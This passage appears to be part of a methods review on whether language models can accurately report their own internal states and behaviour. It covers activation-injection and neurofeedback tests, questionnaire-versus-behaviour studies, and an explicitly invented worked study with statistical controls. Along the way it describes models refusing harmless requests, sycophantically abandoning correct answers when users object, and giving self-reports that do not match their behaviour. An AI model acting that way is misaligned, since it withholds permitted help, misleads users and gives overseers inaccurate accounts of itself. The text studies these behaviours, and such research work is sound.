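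If a model can't tell injections from text in the prompt, a "yes" in the original experiment is weak evidence that it detected something specific to its activations. But models that fail may be bad at the three-way question rather than lack access to their activations. In a gaslight trial, the sentences about sushi are in the prompt, so any careful reader could see that the prompt had been manipulated without looking at activations. Singh and colleagues could check this by giving the same prompts to another model, with no injection, and asking whether they contain a manipulative instruction. If most models can answer that question but still confuse injections with text, the result would be stronger evidence against detection.

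Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts probably produce nearly the same activations as an injection. In those cases, a model could have perfect access to its activations and still be unable to say how they arose. Outsiders also can't run the three-way test on the models that Lindsey studied, because Anthropic does not give them access to Claude's activations.

### Predicting labels computed from activations

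Injections are artificial, so some researchers ask models about the activations that ordinary text produces. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted a method called neurofeedback, in which people see a live score computed from their brain activity and learn to change it. Their version for language models has four steps:

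1. Choose a direction in the model's activations at one layer. A direction is a list of numbers w, one for each activation.
2. Give the model a sentence, average its activations over the words, and compute the score w·h, where h is the average.
3. Turn the score into a label, 1 if it is high and 0 if it is low.
4. Show the model many sentences with their labels, then a new sentence, and ask for its label.

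The sentences describe moral or immoral acts, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Some tests used the direction that best separated the moral sentences from the immoral ones. Others used a principal component, which is a direction along which the activations vary a lot. Finding it required no information about morality.

Llama-3.1-8B's predictions improved with more examples. They were best for the moral direction, and better for components that accounted for more of the variation. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their activations, which they call a "metacognitive space".

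A model can tell moral sentences from immoral ones just by reading them, so predicting these labels may need no self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues explain the problem with the data processing inequality, a theorem about information. If x is the sentence, y the label and ŷ a prediction based only on the sentence, then

I(ŷ; y) ≤ I(x; y)

where I is the mutual information. No calculation on the sentence can yield more information about the label than the sentence contains. The limit matters only if it is low. When the sentence contains a lot of information about the label, a predictor with no access to the activations can do well too, so a high score is not evidence of access.

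Singh and colleagues tested how well the labels could be predicted from the sentence alone by training a simple classifier on the model's input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each piece of text before the model processes it in context. For the principal components, this classifier usually predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The model may therefore have learned only which kinds of sentence went with each label.

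To remove the moral direction's connection with morality, the researchers shuffled the moral and immoral labels at random and found the direction that best fitted the shuffled labels. They then used this direction to label new sentences. These labels still came from the model's own activations but no longer matched any obvious feature of the text. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fell almost to the level they would reach by always giving the more common label.

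### Whether random relabelling is too strict

The shuffling removes any easy way to learn the random labels from the sentences without using the model's weights. Singh and colleagues say that a sentence contains almost no information about its random label. As with their definition of privileged access, this can't be literally true, because an outsider with a copy of the model could compute every label from the text.

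Using random labels may also remove the kind of state that a model could report. A direction fitted to random labels need not correspond to any concept, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models do worse on directions that have no clear meaning or account for little variation. People can sometimes report that they are afraid, but nobody expects them to report a random weighted sum of their neurons' activity. A model that could report only meaningful states would therefore fail this test.

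The test may also have given the model too few examples. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations at each layer but received fewer than 500 labelled sentences. Even a method with full access to the activations might not be able to work out an arbitrary direction from so few. Researchers can check this by training a classifier on the activations with the same examples. If the classifier does well and the model doesn't, the model has failed to use information that was available. If the classifier fails too, the task is too hard to be informative.

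Ji-An and colleagues' original result therefore isn't good evidence that models have access to their activations, because with random labels, success disappeared along with the clues in the text. This doesn't show that models lack such access. Ji-An and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their paper didn't claim that the method reveals metacognitive abilities beyond those seen in ordinary learning from examples in the prompt, but it assumed that a model must monitor its activations to make accurate predictions, and the controls count against that assumption.

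Labels with a less obvious connection to the text might avoid the problem. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave models false statements that contradicted what the models had learned. In one prompt, they stated that Fiat made the Infiniti QX and asked who made it (the right answer is Nissan). To measure how strongly each answer was present while the model responded, they copied the model's activations into a separate prompt with an instruction to talk about whatever the activations represented. An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of copied activations that led the model to mention it.

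They sorted these values into three levels and asked the model to predict the level from 30 examples. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the same levels using only the embeddings of two names, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat". The table shows accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of examples from each level, so random guessing would score about 0.33.

| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
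|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Classifier, subject and false answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Classifier, true and false answers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The classifiers needed no information about the conflict between the two answers. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have detected how common the names are, since models learn more about common things and are less easily swayed from what they have learned. The table shows only that the names contain enough information to explain the models' modest success. It doesn't show that a model does worse than an outsider with the same information, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from only 30.

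Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also changed the activations while keeping the text the same. When they injected a state representing the false answer, the models predicted a higher level for that answer and a lower one for the true answer. The text can't explain this change because it stayed the same. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may be estimating the level from its representation of the names, in which case the injection changes what the model takes the names to be. The predictions would then depend on the activations, but not because the model was monitoring how strongly it held a belief. Steinmetz Yalon and co-author Geva helped with the critique by sharing their data and answering questions about the method, but this was not a published response to it.

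Another way to rule out the text as an explanation is to keep the output fixed and use a meaningful direction in the model's activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) did this to test whether models can control their activations. Ji-An and colleagues had reported such control, but mainly when the model could write its own sentence, and a model can produce "moral" activations just by writing about something kind. Aoki and colleagues instead told the model to repeat the same neutral sentence 50 times and try to raise a score, without explaining what the score measured. In one condition the score measured how positive the sentence appeared from the model's activations, in another it measured how negative the sentence appeared, and in a third it was random.

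If the models could control the state, their activations should have become more positive in the first condition and more negative in the second. For film-review sentences, middle-layer activations became more positive in all three conditions, including the one with random scores, so repeating the exchange must itself have shifted them. Across four models and three sets of sentences, Aoki and colleagues found some statistically significant differences between conditions, but they were small and inconsistent.

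A model might be able to report a state that it can't control, so this failure doesn't settle whether models can monitor their activations. To test monitoring in the same way, researchers could keep the sentence fixed, inject a meaningful concept at random strengths, and ask the model to predict labels that depend on the strength. The sentence would contain no information about the label, but the injected direction would still represent a concept. Hahami and colleagues ran a similar test comparing two injection strengths, and their small Llama model did well when the injections were in its early layers.

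## Comparing self-reports with behaviour across many models

Personality researchers test self-reports by giving many people the same questionnaire, measuring the matching behaviour, and checking whether people who claim more of a trait also show more of it. This doesn't require changing anyone's behaviour or examining their brains. Researchers can do the same with language models by treating each model as one person. If the models that call themselves cautious also act more cautiously than the others, their self-reports contain some information about how the models differ.

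A description shared by all models can't produce a correlation between self-reports and behaviour across models. If every model rates its caution at 4 out of 5, the ratings don't vary, so they can't correlate with behaviour. If a shared description makes up only part of each answer, it moves every model's score by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged. Comparing models this way doesn't test whether a model knows in which situations it will misbehave, which Blandfort and Pawar tested.

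### A questionnaire written for language models

Most earlier studies gave models questionnaires written for people, so a weak result might only mean that human traits describe language models poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) instead used 300 items about things that assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. 240 items were statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The other 60 described a situation and offered four possible responses. Each of the 25 models, which came from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

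Contreras then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. It produced five traits, measured by 100 of the statements: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a kickball team name, and collected five responses to each. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 responses, using one statement per trait. Three language models each rated all the responses except those from models by the same developer.

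| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human and AI ratings | Reliability of human ratings | First column corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 | | |

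The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Human and AI ratings agreed much better with each other, so the models differed in ways observers could see.

Observers agreed more about guardedness than about any other trait, yet the models' self-reports tended slightly in the opposite direction from the observers' ratings. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded than average.

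Guardedness may have meant something slightly different in the questionnaire than it did to the raters. Only six of the questionnaire's 16 statements are about refusing requests or treating them as risky. Most of the others describe an impersonal style, such as relying on standard references. The raters judged whether the model "held back from fully engaging with what was asked" on all 20 prompts, including one about the difference between crocodiles and alligators. On the four prompts chosen to bring out guardedness, the correlation between questionnaire scores and ratings was 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. The study is therefore good evidence that a model's guardedness score doesn't predict how much it seems to hold back in general, but weaker evidence that models are wrong about what they refuse.

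Much of the correlation for verbosity, the apparent exception, depends on one model. GPT-5.4 Nano rated its own verbosity 3.72 standard deviations below average, far lower than any other model did, and people also rated it the least verbose. The scores that Contreras lists for each model give a correlation of about 0.35, slightly below the reported 0.40. Without GPT-5.4 Nano, the correlation falls to about 0.11. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words the models wrote (0.12).

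The models' answers were very stable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between the first and second halves of the 30 runs. But they depended on the type of question. Contreras ranked the models by their answers to the 60 situations and by their answers to statements about the same tendencies, and the two rankings were almost unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07). A model can therefore give the same answer every time without that answer reflecting a general view of itself.

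The choice of rater also affected the results for responsiveness, where self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. Contreras suggests that the rating models and the self-reporting models may have learned a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The difference between the correlations is only just significant (p = 0.04) and would not be significant after correcting for testing five traits. Still, a researcher who had used only AI raters would have concluded that models describe their responsiveness fairly well.

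### Noise and the number of models

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that is not noise. If r_xx is the reliability of the questionnaire and r_yy that of the behavioural measure, the usual correction for noise is

corrected r = observed r / √(r_xx × r_yy)

If the observed correlation is 0.20 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.20/0.65, or 0.31. The denominator is the noise ceiling, now adjusted for noise in the self-reports as well as in the behaviour.

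The last column of the table uses this correction. It hardly changes the correlation for guardedness, so noisy ratings can't explain that result. It raises the correlation for verbosity from 0.40 to 0.71, but widens the interval by the same factor. The interval was −0.18 to 0.70 and becomes about −0.3 to 1.25, which extends past 1, the highest possible correlation. The correction estimates how strong a relationship would be without noise, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence that one exists.

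The number of models is a more serious limit. To test whether a correlation differs from zero, researchers calculate

t = r × √((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

where n is the number of models. With 25 models, t has to exceed 2.07 to be significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.40. The number of models needed to detect a true correlation r with 80% power, meaning four times out of five, is approximately

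n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84)/artanh(r))²

Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.30 takes about 85 models. A study of 25 models would detect it only about 30% of the time.

The result for any single trait is therefore compatible with different conclusions. For example, the interval for boldness runs from −0.33 to 0.47. The average over the five traits is more informative, because its upper limit is 0.18. Correcting for noise would raise that limit to a little under 0.3, so models' self-reports could still be weakly accurate on average, but probably not much more accurate than that.

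### Models from the same developer

These calculations treat every model as a separate case, but models from one developer often share training data and methods. The three Claude models in Contreras's study rated their own responsiveness 1.48 to 1.69 standard deviations above average, and their deference 1.42 to 1.61 above. Together, the three models add little more information about self-reports than one would.

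If related models resemble each other in both self-reports and behaviour, chance correlations become larger. When there is no true relationship, the effective number of models is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + k × ρ_x × ρ_y)

where k is the average number of relatives each model has in the study, ρ_x is the correlation between relatives' self-reports, and ρ_y is the correlation between their behaviour. Suppose a study has five models from each of five developers, and both correlations are 0.8. The 25 models then count as about 7. Contreras's sample is better, because 13 of the 25 models have no relative in it. With the same resemblance, they would count as about 15, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.51 to be significant.

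How much related models resemble each other depends on what researchers measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors if they share a developer or a base architecture. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when 15 small models estimated quantities, they all tended to make the same errors, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than the rest.

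Models from different developers can be similar too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. If all the models share a similarity equally, it moves all their scores together. This leaves smaller differences to measure but doesn't create a false correlation between self-reports and behaviour. A false correlation can arise when some models resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

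Groups of similarly trained models can produce a correlation between self-reports and behaviour without any self-knowledge. Suppose one company trains its models to write short answers and describe themselves as concise, while another trains its models to write thorough answers and describe themselves as thorough. Across both companies' models, self-reports will correlate with behaviour. But within each company, the model that calls itself the most concise may write answers no shorter than the others do.

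Researchers can check whether the result depends on one developer by leaving out each developer in turn. When Contreras did so, the correlation for verbosity stayed between 0.20 and 0.47. However, this check doesn't remove the resemblance among the remaining models. A stricter check is to subtract each developer's average from its models' scores and correlate what is left. That requires several models from each developer, and only four of the 17 developers in Contreras's study had more than one.

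A model's public reputation could also produce a correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour. If people often write that a company's models refuse too many requests, the company's next model can learn both this and who made it from its training text. It may then report that it refuses a lot. The report would be specific to that company's models and probably true, but anyone who had read the same text could have said the same about the model.

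To test whether a model's reputation could explain a match between its self-reports and its behaviour, researchers can ask other models to fill in the questionnaire about the named model. If their answers predict its behaviour as well as its own answers do, reputation is enough to explain the match. Researchers can also tell the model that it is a different one and check whether its answers change to fit the new name. Contreras's results are mostly close to zero, so they don't need this explanation, but a clear positive result would need these controls.

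### Varying one model instead

Because there are so few independent models, researchers may want to get more data by varying each one. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, did this with 11 models and four tasks (this is a different study from the one on activation patterns and gambling). The tasks were:

- a card game that measures risk-taking
- moral dilemmas in which the model sees an opposing opinion and can change its answer, to measure sycophancy
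- factual questions for which the model states its confidence twice, to measure honesty
- a word-association test of implicit bias

Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. The models filled in either a general personality questionnaire or questions about the task, such as whether they intended to follow a certain policy in the card game. Each task had two policies, for example judging independently or deferring when uncertain, which gave about 54 observations for each model and task. The researchers calculated the correlation between self-reports and behaviour within each model, then averaged the results over the models.

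The general questionnaire predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07. The table shows the results for the task-specific questions.

| Task | Same conversation, varied settings | Separate conversations, varied settings | Separate conversations, varied personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
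| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

The sycophancy result disappeared in separate conversations because answering the questions in a shared conversation had changed the behaviour. After questions about judging independently, models almost never gave in to the opposing opinion. After questions about deferring when uncertain, they gave in 43% of the time, compared with 55% with no questionnaire. A self-report that stays in the context can therefore seem to predict behaviour that the question or the answer has influenced.

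The honesty result mostly held up, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. Kocielnik and colleagues note that for every task except the card game, the observations from a single conversation formed two clusters, one for each policy. The correlation therefore mainly shows whether a model acts more in line with the policy it rates higher. If all models prefer the same policy because of a shared idea of how assistants should behave, the correlation will be high for the models that happen to act that way and low for the rest. In separate conversations, the correlation was at least 0.86 for three models and no more than 0.15 for seven others. Unlike a comparison between models, a correlation within each model doesn't rule out that the self-reports come from this shared idea.

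For the last column of the table, the researchers replaced the varied settings with 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower or a TV set designer. The personas made self-reports more repeatable. For openness, one of the general personality traits, the correlation between a model's scores in two separate conversations was 0.01 with varied settings and 0.61 with personas. Models showed hardly any stable differences in openness with varied settings, so we can conclude little from the failure of those scores to predict behaviour in a separate conversation. Personas gave the models more stable differences to report, but behaviour still did not follow the reports more closely, and every model that had lacked a clearly positive correlation between the two still lacked one.

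Comparing different models tests whether self-reports reflect differences that come from the models' own training. Giving one model different personas tests instead whether an instruction changes its self-reports and behaviour together. Because the instruction is in the context both when the model reports and when its behaviour is measured, a model told to be a discus thrower could succeed by working out what a discus thrower would say and do.

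The two kinds of variation can also give opposite results. Kocielnik and colleagues separated them with a regression:

y = b₀ + b_within × (x − x̄) + b_between × x̄

Here x is a self-report under one set of conditions, x̄ is that model's average self-report, and y is its behaviour. In the data from shared conversations, models with higher average neuroticism scores took fewer risks, as psychologists would expect. The standardised slope in that direction was 0.63 between models but practically zero (−0.05) within them. For honesty, the slope was larger within models (0.47) than between them (0.14, an uncertain estimate). *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also separates the two comparisons. It found that, within individual models, stronger agreement with a statement about a trait sometimes went with less of the matching behaviour.

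Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports could still help people choose between models. The neuroticism result supports this, but it comes from only 11 models and covers only one of the eight pairings of a general trait with a task. In another pairing, models that rated themselves as more open showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

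## A worked study with its controls

This section follows an invented study from start to finish to show what each control adds. The study tests whether a model can identify in which of 40 school subjects it abandons correct answers when a user challenges them. The numbers are made up, except in sentences that name a real study.

The researchers give the model 30 exam questions in each subject. Whenever it answers correctly, a scripted user insists on a different option, and a program records whether the model switches. The measured rate for each subject is the share of these challenged answers that the model switches. With this many conversations, the noise ceiling (the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach) is 0.85.

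To collect the self-reports, the researchers ask the model how many of 100 correct answers in a subject it would give up if the user objected. They ask ten times per subject, each time in a new conversation with no system prompt. Half of the time, they instead ask how many answers it would keep, and subtract the reply from 100. They then average the results for each subject.

They fix the wording and scoring in advance, and decide that only a positive correlation will count as success. The last rule matters because Blandfort and Pawar found that some models rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave way most. A researcher who could reverse the expected sign after seeing the results might present such a finding as self-knowledge.

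### Stage one: testing the model as it is

The researchers also ask the model about AI assistants in general, and ask several other models about themselves. They score each of the other models separately and average the correlations.

| Answers | Correlation with the model's measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.45 |
| The model, about AI assistants in general | 0.38 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.40 |

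They first work out how precise the 0.45 is. A correlation can't exceed 1, so its sampling error is lopsided, and the usual method converts it to a scale on which the error is roughly symmetrical:

Z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For r = 0.45, Z is 0.485. With n subjects, the standard error of Z is 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.164 for 40 subjects. The 95% interval for Z is 0.485 ± 1.96 × 0.164, or 0.162 to 0.807, which converts back to correlations of 0.16 to 0.67. The self-reports therefore contain some information about where the model gives way, but how much is very uncertain.

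The researchers then compare 0.45 with 0.38. They can't treat these correlations as results from two separate samples, because they scored both sets of answers against the same 40 measured rates. If the measured rate for law came out too high by chance, that error affects both correlations, and much of it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A paired test accounts for this by using the correlation between the two sets of answers, which is 0.70 here.

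*cocor.dep.groups.overlap function*, the documentation for a piece of statistical software, lists ten tests for this situation. One of them, by Steiger, calculates

z = (Z₁ − Z₂) × √(n − 3) / √(2 − 2c)

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two converted correlations, and c measures how far their errors move together. If s is the correlation between the two sets of answers and m is the average of the two correlations being compared, then

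c = (s(1 − 2m²) − ½m²(1 − 2m² − s²)) / (1 − m²)²

In the invented study, c is 0.65 and z is 0.61, far below the 1.96 needed for significance (p = 0.54). The 95% interval for the difference between the correlations runs from −0.16 to 0.30. The difference from the other models' answers is even smaller.

It would be a mistake to test each correlation separately against zero and conclude that the self-reports were better because only theirs was significant. Suppose the answers about AI in general had correlated with behaviour at only 0.30. With 40 subjects, the self-reports' 0.45 is significantly above zero and 0.30 is not, but the paired test would give z = 1.29, so the difference between them would not be significant. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), who introduced the *cocor* software, describe this mistake as frequent in published research.

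After stage one, the researchers can claim that the self-reports are somewhat accurate, but they have not shown that the reports contain anything specific to this model. General knowledge about AI assistants, or about which subjects are hard, could explain the whole result. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar in real models. When they showed models the exact sycophancy questions, self-reports correlated with behaviour at 0.37, and answers about AI in general correlated at 0.43.

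The researchers have not shown that self-knowledge is absent either, since the interval includes advantages of up to 0.30. To rule out an advantage of more than 0.05 with this one model, they would need more than 700 subjects. In practice, they would have to test more models.

### Stage two: teaching a random pattern

The researchers now give the model a pattern that nobody could guess. They rank the subjects by measured rate and pair neighbours in the ranking. For each pair, they toss a coin to decide which subject the model will learn to yield in and which it will learn to hold firm in. Pairing keeps the new pattern almost unrelated to the old one, whereas choosing 20 subjects at random without pairing could produce a pattern that resembles the old one by chance.

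They then fine-tune the model on conversations in which a user challenges a correct answer. The final reply in each conversation is just an option letter, so no example contains a sentence such as "I stand by my answer". The trained model has clearly learned the behaviour, since on new exam questions it gives way 85% of the time in the 20 yielding subjects and 10% of the time in the others.

| Answers after the training | Correlation with the new behaviour |
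|---|---|
| Trained model, about itself | 0.41 |
| Unmodified model, about itself | 0.02 |
| Trained model, about AI assistants in general | 0.09 |

The unmodified model's answers show that common sense alone is almost no help in predicting the new behaviour. The third row tests whether training taught the model only that assistants in general give way on legal questions, and nothing about itself in particular. If so, its answers about AI in general should fit the new behaviour about as well as its self-reports do.

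The self-reports beat both baselines in paired tests, but the differences are only just significant (p = 0.04 for each). The researchers therefore train four more copies of the original model, each with new coin tosses. If the averages over all five copies match those in the table, the interval around 0.41 narrows from 0.11–0.64 to about 0.28–0.52. The copies also serve as outsiders for one another, since they differ only in their training. If each copy's reports fit its own pattern but not the others', the reports must depend on what that copy learned.

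The researchers can now claim that the reports are specific to the model, but they are still poor estimates of how often the model gives way. On average, the trained model predicts a rate only about 16 percentage points higher for the yielding subjects than for the firm ones, while the true difference is 75 points.

These results do not show privileged access. A second model trained on the same examples might do equally well, or the first model may be repeating a description it stored during training, such as "I give way in law". The real study by Plunkett and colleagues has the same limitation.

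### Stage three: reversing the pattern

To test whether the reports are a fixed description, the researchers fine-tune each copy a second time, again using only examples, to swap the cases where it yields with those where it holds firm. They then measure the behaviour again, because reports that change only partway would be accurate if the behaviour had also changed only partway. They find that the behaviour has reversed almost completely.

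The old and new descriptions disagree about all 40 subjects, so every subject is informative. The new reports correlate with the new behaviour at 0.20, about half the earlier 0.41. The old reports would have correlated with the new behaviour at about −0.41, so the reports have changed a lot. A correlation of zero would have been ambiguous, because training that merely erased the old description would also produce it. With five copies, the interval around 0.20 runs from about 0.06 to 0.33, whereas with one copy it would include zero.

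The researchers can claim that the reports partly change when the model changes. A description fixed in the first round can't explain a positive correlation with the reversed behaviour, but remnants of that description might explain why the correlation is so low. The researchers could look at individual subjects, since some descriptions may have changed fully and others not at all. They could also continue the training and see whether the correlation rises.

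One explanation remains after all three stages. Each round of training may have taught the model a new self-description alongside the new behaviour, which is an example of causal bypassing. If the second round only partly replaced the first description, the reports would shift partway towards the new behaviour even if they didn't draw on the tendency that makes the model give way. Reports that did draw on that tendency could also produce a correlation of 0.20 if the old description still interfered, so the size of the correlation can't distinguish between the two cases.

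A person can also be right about themselves by relying on general knowledge. *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* gives the example of someone who has read that people generally use a certain mental shortcut and correctly says that they use it too, without having noticed themselves doing so.

The researchers could make this explanation less likely by asking about subjects that neither round of training covered. A model trained to yield in chemistry may also start to yield in pharmacology, and a description stored for chemistry alone would not predict this. But the description might spread to related subjects as the behaviour does, so accurate reports about pharmacology would not rule the explanation out.

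### Matching controls to explanations

Blandfort and Pawar include a table that matches their controls to possible reasons why self-reports fail, such as noisy measurements or misunderstood questions. The table below does the same for possible reasons why self-reports succeed.

| Rival explanation | Control that excludes it | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model read the answer in its prompt or earlier replies | A new conversation for each question, with no system prompt | The correlation disappears in new conversations |
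| The researchers chose the wording or scoring that worked best | Fixing both in advance and testing on new subjects | The correlation disappears on the new subjects |
| The model gives higher numbers for some subjects whatever the question | Asking also how many answers it would keep | The same subjects get higher numbers for both questions |
| The model used general knowledge about AI | The same question about AI in general, and other models' answers about themselves | These answers fit the behaviour about as well as the self-reports, as in stage one |
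| Common sense about the subjects happened to fit the new behaviour | A random pattern, with the unmodified model as a baseline | The unmodified model's answers also fit the new behaviour |
| Training changed the model's idea of all assistants | Asking the trained model about AI in general | Those answers change as much as the self-reports |
| An outsider could learn as much from the same examples | A second model trained on the same examples to predict the first | It predicts the behaviour equally well |
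| The model repeats a description fixed in the first round of training | Reversing the behaviour | The reports still match the old behaviour |
| Each round of training taught a matching description | None in this study; it would take a change to the tendency that has no other route to the report | The behaviour changes but the report does not |

The invented study did not train a second model to predict the first, so it leaves two rows unresolved. Comparing the two models' predictions would test for privileged access, but it would not rule out the possibility that the first model learned a matching description in training.

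### If the budget allows only three controls

Asking questions takes much less compute than measuring behaviour. In the invented study, each measurement takes 1,200 conversations, while a full set of answers about AI in general takes 400 short replies. Blandfort and Pawar likewise found that measuring behaviour took far more compute than most predictions. But some ways of asking take many calls. Their list method, in which models say only how many items apply to them, used roughly half of all their prediction calls.

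With room for only three controls, a researcher should keep these:

1. **A new conversation for each question.** This costs almost nothing, and without it a model might only be describing what it has just read.
2. **The same question about AI in general.** It tests for generic knowledge before the training, and after the training it shows whether the model has changed its view of all assistants.
3. **A random pattern taught by examples, with the unmodified model as a baseline.** This is the most expensive of the three because it requires fine-tuning and a second measurement, but it is the only one that makes general knowledge useless for predicting the behaviour.

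The reversal is the first step to cut. It requires another round of fine-tuning and another 1,200 conversations for each copy, and it still leaves open an explanation that was possible before. But researchers can't claim that the reports reflect later changes to the model if they skip it.

When outsiders can't fine-tune a model, as with many commercial ones, other models' answers about themselves should replace the third control. The study then ends at stage one, and general knowledge remains a possible explanation unless the self-reports clearly beat both kinds of outside answer.
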